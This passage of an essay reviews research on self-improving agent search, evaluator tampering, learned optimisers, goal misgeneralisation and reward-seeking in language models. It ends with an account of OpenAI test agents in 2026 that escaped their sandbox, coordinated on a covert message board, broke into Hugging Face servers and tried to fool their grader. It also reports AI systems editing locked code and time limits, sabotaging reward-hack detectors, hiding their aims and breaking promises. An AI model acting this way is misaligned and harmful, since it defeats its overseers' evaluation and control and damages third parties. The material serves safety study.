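Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Twice, an ancestor of the best agent scored worse than its parent, but the archive kept those lines going. The improvement carried over to a different set of tests, Polyglot, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original.

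The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses a hand-written procedure to turn test logs into a plan for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. The new system's median accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 71%. The starting figure is misleadingly low, because the first agent merely failed to answer in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 71%.

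Other successors change how the search picks or modifies agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before deciding what to change.

"Self-improving" can suggest that everything in these systems is open to change, but a lot stays fixed:

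| System | What the search can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Players, level designer and tasks | Formula for the reward |
| ACES | Puzzles and solutions | List of skills, labelling model |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate program | Problem and evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, test tasks, rules for choosing and keeping agents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including how it improves itself | Language model, test tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

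*Hyperagents* notes that a system that can modify every part of itself could, in principle, also modify its evaluation. But then an agent could get a perfect score by changing one line, and the score would no longer show whether the agent had improved.

### When the fixed part isn't fixed

A programmer may intend the evaluator to be fixed but leave it open to tampering, for instance by running candidate programs on the same computer as the evaluator. Alex Novikov, who worked on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some candidates changed the inputs to the test or returned kinds of output that the scoring code couldn't handle properly. One candidate found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

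*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents two such failures in a search for programs that save memory by deciding which parts of a text a language model can discard. One program scored highly while doing essentially nothing, because the evaluator didn't check that the output fitted the memory limit. Adding that check fixed the problem. In a later run, a program gained its score by changing code that the researchers had marked as locked. The search software didn't enforce the marks, and its default instructions to the language model didn't mention them. The researchers threw out that program and reported an earlier one.

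The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When one took too long, it edited its script to extend the limit to four hours. In another run, it made the script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed. Its developers found these changes easy to spot and fix.

A language model may recognise a shortcut when it writes one, but the search would keep the shortcut even if it arose by accident. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues on tiny self-copying programs that understood nothing. The researchers tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs typical of the test.

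An exploit can also take over an archive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one falsely high-scoring program can dominate the choice of parents. Suppose a system picks parents in proportion to their scores, and its archive holds 99 honest programs with a score of 1 and one cheating program with a score of 100. The cheating program will be chosen 100/199 ≈ 50% of the time. Once there are ten copies of it, one of them will be chosen 1,000/1,099 ≈ 91% of the time. The paper's remedy is to have a separate agent read each program that passes and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. This should help, although ACES and Rainbow Teaming show that a search can fool a language model acting as a judge.

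### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that such problems are harder to avoid in open-ended search because designers influence the results only indirectly. As with other trained systems, what the designers want, what they reward and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. But in ordinary training, the reward is usually a direct attempt to measure what the designers want. In open-ended search, it is more like a guess about which conditions will produce something good. The paper compares the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products. It also imagines two societies that want to develop the same technology. The one that lets scientists study and share anything may discover new weapons on the way, while the one that controls all research centrally may never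 get the technology.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which they treat as if its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception and care about justice. The researchers suggest that designers might therefore sometimes want agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. But people approve of having outgrown evolution's incentives because they judge the result by human values. An AI system that outgrew its designers' incentives might likewise approve of a result that the designers would hate.

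Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how severe the conflict is. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of an open-ended process. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and failed to control it. They propose several experiments. One is to stop a search partway, make several copies and continue each with different random numbers, to see how far the results diverge. Another is to look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

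*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness to argue that overseers have to keep learning and testing. Suppose overseers accept a product if its expected harm, given what they know at time t, is below some threshold. If the system is novel in the definition's sense, it will keep producing things that are harder to predict from that knowledge, so approval at one time doesn't carry over to later products.

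This is a good argument against one-off safety tests, but it doesn't show that later products will be harmful. An endless supply of new Go strategies, for example, would be unpredictable and harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. They also describe an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must reduce the third. They illustrate this trade-off but don't prove it, and a better test could presumably improve safety without slowing the search or making its results less novel.

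Sheth and colleagues take their real-world evidence from OpenClaw, a system of personal AI agents. One agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting its user's emails. Another reportedly added new instructions to its own configuration file every night, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent seems to have been searching for novelty, so these incidents are better evidence about agents that run for a long time and can edit their own instructions than about open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues recommend slower exploration where mistakes could be severe, limits on how much each product may differ from the last, and oversight that adapts as the system does. They don't want to restrict all open-ended research.

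### How much a reliable evaluator helps

As with formal proofs, a strict check at the end can make the results of a very wide search safe to use. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Its evaluator used each candidate program to build a set, then checked whether any three points in the set were on a line. The search produced the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of such sets.

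A surprising result can also be a discovery when a good simulation is used to check it. The physicist Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program that searched for ways to arrange optical equipment to entangle photons (link their quantum states). His simulator modelled each component with well-understood physics. He thought the equipment he had allowed could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but the program found an arrangement that produced it in ten. Krenn and his supervisor spent days working out how the arrangement did this, and concluded that Krenn had been wrong about the limit.

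*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this approach works only in fields with reliable evaluators. The paper-reviewing task in *Hyperagents*, for example, has no objectively right answers, so its evaluator checks only whether an agent predicts past decisions, including bad ones.

A reliable evaluator must also be one that the candidates can't interfere with. FunSearch's candidates tampered with memory even though the mathematical problems had exact answers. Few evaluators are right from the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reliably produced valid solutions. The evaluator was fixed during each run, but people kept revising it between runs. Revising it this way is reasonable when a bad run wastes only computing time.

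So control and creativity conflict much less than Ecoffet and colleagues feared when people care only about the final product and can check it. The argument still applies to their most ambitious example, a search for general intelligence, because nobody has a way to evaluate whether an intelligent system is beneficial. Human judgement could serve for a while, but Hughes and colleagues point out that people may stop understanding what such a system produces. The system could keep running, but by their definition it would no longer be open-ended for human observers.

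## Do trained systems form goals their designers did not give them?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, on theoretical grounds, that training could produce a learned optimiser (a network that runs its own search) with an objective different from the one used in training. Evolution similarly favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Hubinger's group expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and warned that nobody had a good way to check whether a network contained an optimiser. Researchers have since looked inside some small networks and tested what goals larger ones pursue.

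An emergent goal is an aim that a system pursues consistently although its designers neither specified nor intended it. A network doesn't need to search to have one, because training can give it habits that reliably lead to an outcome the designers didn't intend. A network that does search has no emergent goal if it searches for exactly what the designers wanted.

### When training should favour a network that searches

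Performing well requires a certain amount of selection among possible policies. Training can do this selection in advance by giving the network rules of thumb, or it can produce a network that works out what to do in each situation. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two using a toy model that measures selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining policies.

Suppose training can supply P bits, and the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can apply x bits of search by itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the remaining bits over all N situations, whereas the network can use its whole search ability in each one. Every situation therefore gets

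x + (P − f(x))/N.

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best choices of x are as follows:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with learned search | Bits per situation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Learned search is hardly worth building for two situations, but for 1,000 it gives ten times as much selection per situation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect diverse environments to encourage learned optimisers, and they suggest that developers could build many narrow systems instead of one general one.

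The model assumes that a search is equally hard to build whatever the value of N. That is doubtful, because a search is useful only if the network can identify its options, predict what they lead to and judge the results, and learning to do this may be harder in a more varied world. A large enough collection of rules of thumb might also do well on most realistic tasks, but it can't do well on all of them. For example, there is no useful rule of thumb for recovering a password from its cryptographic hash, so a system has to try candidates.

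Hubinger and colleagues list several other conditions:

- Training that prefers simple networks should favour search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one long maze.
- Memory helps, since a network can store intermediate results.
- Tasks that involve predicting people may help too, because people plan, and a network could reuse whatever it has learned about planning.
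- Built-in search, like AlphaGo's tree search, reduces the benefit of learning another one. So does a penalty on the time the network takes to compute its answer.

### Why its objective might be the wrong one

Training selects networks by what they do, so it can't directly select the objective inside them. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot tries to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well while the floor is the easiest source of dust, but when it finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

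They give two main reasons why training might settle on such a proxy. First, many objectives fit the same training data, and only a few of them are right everywhere. Second, a good proxy saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes that calculation unnecessary. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, limited agents did better with a penalty for thirst, which supports a similar point about rewards. Because proxies can save computation, penalising computing time could backfire. The penalty discourages learned search, but where search appears anyway, it favours proxies that need little computation.

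A wrong objective can also stay hidden because the system misunderstands the world. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean a room properly until it learns that the dirt still exists. The researchers worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which the system understands its training well enough to behave as though it had the intended objective.

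### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence that networks learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained an agent to play it with ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The agent solved more puzzles when it was allowed extra computation before its first move, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

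Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves in an agent of this design. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. One probe looked at the activity for a single square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. It did far better than a probe that saw only the board.
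2. They drew the predictions for all squares as arrows. The arrows formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route was blocked, the network often replaced it with another.
3. They changed the activity to see whether behaviour followed. In specially designed levels with a short and a long route, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one.

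When the change concerned the agent's own path, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers the researchers altered. When the change concerned the path of a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked in at most about a third of cases on average.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe could predict the agent's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours, so it seems to have learned to take extra time to plan before making a push it couldn't undo. Nobody had designed this behavior, and the agent lost 0.1 points for every extra step.

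A network can have a plan without searching for one. The 2024 work found no sign that the network generated several complete plans and picked the one with the highest value, though the researchers had low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, explains much of the mechanism. Some parts of the network's memory each represent one direction of movement. Activity there spreads from square to square, extending a route. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it. Where two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 parts that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

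The team conclude that learned optimisers with goals exist and that this network is one. They equate the strength of the activity with the value the network gives to a move. They also point to a small mismatch with the training reward, which penalises every step, whereas the stored values do not depend on path length. The network tends to take short routes only because they usually link a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

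This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described, although their definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and here the objective is spread over activity at targets and walls. The mismatch is harmless. The plans also consist only of directions in which boxes and the player move, so they could not refer to the computer running the game. This fits the earlier argument about chess programs.

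### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network still plays strongly on its own, and they asked whether it looks ahead or only recognises good-looking positions.

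The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. A probe could read the player's second move (the third move of the puzzle, counting the opponent's reply) from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity at the square where that move would end with activity from a slightly altered position. In one layer, this cut the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The same change at the most sensitive of the 61 squares without a special role in the puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

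*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a puzzle. The signal for the seventh move was weak but stronger than in a random network, so that move may be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. Cruz also examined positions with two promising lines of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it evaluates both.

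A network can find the right answer and then not use it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the chess engine Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the network's final output was a different move. Many of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. The look-ahead was working normally, but late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had found and then dropped the winning move.

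The designers did not ask for this caution. The network learns to predict moves chosen by the full engine's tree search, which would have put almost all its weight on the winning move in these positions. So the network had acquired a preference that usually helps but sometimes overrides its own look-ahead. Knowing that a system plans, or even what it has planned, therefore isn't enough to predict what it will do.

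### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

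A success rate alone can hide an unintended goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a comparison agent got it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. The difference may only reflect practice at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

More varied training fixes the problem surprisingly easily. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, the agent then found coins anywhere. But developers have to know which features to vary. The original levels already differed in almost every way except the coin's position.

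In another experiment, an agent in a maze game learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, although it earned points only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, but half as many in the test. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were now useless.

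In the other experiment, the researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall. The agent ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward, which had guided the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. This part and the part that chose the agent's actions therefore favoured different things, neither of which was the coin.

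Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser. The agent may just have learned to press "right" and jump over things. That is enough to count as a goal in the behavioural sense, but such a goal can't extend beyond the level.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Language models have a much wider range of possible aims. A study Anthropic published in November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in documents or in a prompt, and then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. One way to cheat is to make the program exit early with a signal that every test has passed.

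After the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, in about half the cases it reasoned about how to appear well behaved while hiding its real aims. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

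Preventing the cheating helped, as did more varied safety training and telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. The last method, called inoculation prompting, cut the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. The likely explanation is that human-written text links cheating with bad character, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating also makes it more like a character who does other forbidden things. Cheating no longer implies bad character when it is permitted.

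Højmark and colleagues warn that a model trained with inoculation prompting can still generalise in undesirable ways. The effect of the permission also seems to depend on how the model receives it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message, that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weak spots. This did not prevent misalignment from spreading.

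The Anthropic experiment is good evidence that training on one flaw can have broad effects, but weaker evidence for a single hidden goal. Sabotage, evasive answers and cheating could all come from one goal, or they could be separate habits of a character the model has learned to play. The researchers also made the cheating more likely by describing it beforehand, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

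### Does the model want to please its grader?

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each answer. A system that does whatever the grader rewards behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader's scores match the developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two systems apart. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

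Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because capable models often recognise such a setup as a test. The researchers instead used invented documents:

1. They wrote thousands of articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
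3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. If the grader prefers that style in the first copy's documents, the gap of 50 percentage points favours the grader. A model that followed users' preferences would show a gap in the opposite direction. The documents need opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one preference per document set, models often treated it as shared by everyone else.

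To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In every pairing that included the grader, the model favored the grader more as the run went on. Pairings without the grader, such as users against EU law, changed comparatively little, so later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

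The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One version of the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and the other version reversed these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
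|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did at 87%, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They do show that its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Training a model to cheat had an even clearer effect on its programming style. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models had probably learned something broader than those.

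These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the released o3 had further training. But newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model never mentioned a grader. When Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

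Removing the tendency may be difficult. Developers can usually correct a proxy by adding situations where it leads to the wrong behaviour, as with the randomly placed coins. But a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards in those situations will score just as well as one with the intended goal, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues suggest watching the gap during training as an early warning that the grader is rewarding something the developers don't want, though they don't offer a fix.

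The measurement also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Approval might be the model's goal in itself, or a means of keeping training from changing some other goal. The model would behave the same way in both cases until the grader lost its influence.

### How a wider world model widens a goal

The things a system's goals can refer to depend on its model of the world, meaning whatever inside it lets it predict the results of actions. A Sokoban network, for example, can't aim at a grader because it has no representation of one.

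In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that sufficiently general agents must have a model of their environment. The proof applies to an agent that can pursue many different goals, including some that take many steps, and that succeeds at each almost as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who observes such an agent's choices can reconstruct how its environment works from those choices alone.

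For example, imagine a lever that opens a door with some unknown probability. An agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent has to commit to one by its first action, and a competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than" to "at most" when k goes from 69 to 70, we can infer that the probability is about 70%, even if the agent never stored that number anywhere obvious.

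The guarantee gets tighter as the goals get longer, with the possible error roughly halving when the goals are four times as long. There is no such guarantee for an agent that is competent only at goals one step away, because it can do well without knowing where its actions lead afterwards. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and where it can get from any state to any other, so it applies only loosely to a language model on the internet.

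In the theorem, an agent's goals come from its user, and an agent with a perfect world model could pursue only those. The theorem is therefore not evidence about which goals an agent has of its own. It also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. For example, an agent that can reach any arrangement of boxes in Sokoban needs an accurate model only of that game.

Developers probably can't build a broadly competent system without giving it broad knowledge. An agent that can carry out many long tasks on computers has to predict what happens when it edits a file, restarts a server or uses someone's password. It could then pursue an aim such as "make the tests pass" by changing the test file or the machine that runs the tests, even though its aim had not changed. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff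 in existence. It is harmless only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and with better knowledge it would behave differently under the same objective. Copies of one model would also tend to share whatever aim training had given it, which matters when many of them work together, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### Reasons for doubt

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking policies, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that there is no general reason to expect a network to develop a desire for reward. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their results are compatible with Turner's argument, which leaves open whether particular systems learn to seek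 reward. The o3 versions evidently did to some degree, at least on programming tasks. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they had been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning.

People also dispute the argument that if thousands of objectives fit the training data and only one is right, a learned optimiser will almost certainly have a wrong one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a network is trained on 900 of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the other 100, and only one is entirely correct. Counting these equally would predict that the network does no better than chance on new inputs, but real networks usually do much better.

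Defenders of the argument reply that it should count networks, giving more weight to the kinds that training finds easily, which are usually the simpler ones. That answers the objection about learning in general, but the argument then depends on whether the intended goal is simpler than its rivals. Hubinger and colleagues expected that in most cases several wrong objectives would be simpler than any right one, because there are so many wrong ones. CoinRun fits this, since "go right" is simpler than "find the coin". But this reply also counts against a strong version of the claim. When the coin's position varied, the agents learned to look for the coin, even though countless strange goals, such as seeking the coin only in levels with a certain background, would also have fitted the training levels perfectly. Counting therefore gives a reason to test for wrong goals but very little idea of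 how likely they are.

More fundamentally, trained systems may not have goals at all, in a sense that would let us predict what they do in new conditions. People often can't say what they are ultimately aiming for and change their minds about it. The CoinRun agent's two parts favored different things, and Leela's tendency toward caution overrode its look-ahead. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model shows in some kinds of situation and perhaps not in others. Such a system may have broad abilities without a single objective that they all serve.

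That would weaken the forecast of a system that directs everything it can reach towards a single end, but it wouldn't make such a system safe. The late version of o3 needed no lasting goal to break a promise, only a strong enough preference at the time for finishing the task. But to take a system far outside its task, an aim has to last through many steps and changes of situation. The Sokoban network keeps a plan for about 50 moves, on a small board with no competing tasks. Experiments on language models have mostly measured choices within a single short task, so they don't show how long an unintended aim would last.

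## What did OpenAI's agents do outside their test environment in 2026?

In July 2026, hundreds of language-model agents that OpenAI was testing worked together for several days on a project nobody had given them. They got out of their sandbox, the computing environment meant to confine them, and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the second account with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

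### The task and the boundary

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, obtaining the flag any other way counted as a failure. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking software.

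Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. Many agents shared the same copy of Artifactory. OpenAI intended them to use it only to download software.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

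### From a note to Hugging Face's servers

The first signs came during training on 12 May, when an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet understand how significant the message board was.

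The main events followed quickly:

- On 8 July, an agent that considered its task impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt Artifactory. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the new board.
- On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. This gave them more convenient internet access.
- On 10 July, an agent found working access keys for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board.
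- On 11 July, agents discovered flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and began to run commands on its servers.
- On 12 July, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after first running code on a single machine.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face shut them out.

In all, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which finally set off an alert that led to a full investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI reports that this incident did not affect its customers' data.

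Hugging Face's servers were in the agents' reachable set from the start, because the agents could run commands and the software between them and the internet had flaws. OpenAI didn't know this, much as the designers of the wrapped grid didn't know about its edges. But the grid agent could find its shortcut by chance in a few attempts, while OpenAI's agents had to find and combine a long series of flaws. That raises the question of why OpenAI's agents kept looking.

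### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

This fits the controlled experiments in which models cheated on impossible programming tasks. But the comparison partly reflects which agents had a reason to ask for help on the board, since an agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop. The 93% is good evidence that agents came to the board because they were stuck, but not that every stuck agent would go on to attack another company.

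Some of these tasks had no honest solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit using the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so models may have passed some impossible tasks without using the intended flaw.

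Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow. It found that agents rarely gave up, and often turned to methods further outside the rules as they continued. Extra time could make an agent more likely to take part even if its inclinations never changed, because it would have more chances to come across the board.

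### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also searched the records of earlier training, including the models' chains of thought, the text they write while working on a problem. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not inspect. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

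This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating grew out of legitimate training in which agents used an official tool to work together.

We would expect this if training reinforces whatever earns reward, including ways around a broken task. But the evidence is a trend within one run, and other abilities were improving at the same time. A stronger test would be to train a second model without the rewards for probing and see whether it stayed within its sandbox.

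After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a public product (OpenAI's technical report calls this the Codex setup in one place and the ChatGPT setup in another). These instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, while the research tests used short, generic ones. So even after training, the model's behaviour still depended heavily on its instructions.

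The experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Even 1% may be too much in a large test, because 1% of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found the access keys that all the others could then use.

### What the agents were after

The agents didn't need Hugging Face to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a universal way to cheat. If the agents had submitted those flags, OpenAI's grader would have accepted them.

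But some agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, which says that the grader is supposed to check that the agent used the intended flaw, as well as that the flag is correct. OpenAI's version left out the check for the intended flaw, but the agents didn't know that. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, for example by replacing the target program with an easier one or altering the record of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the whole effort didn't improve the agents' scores.

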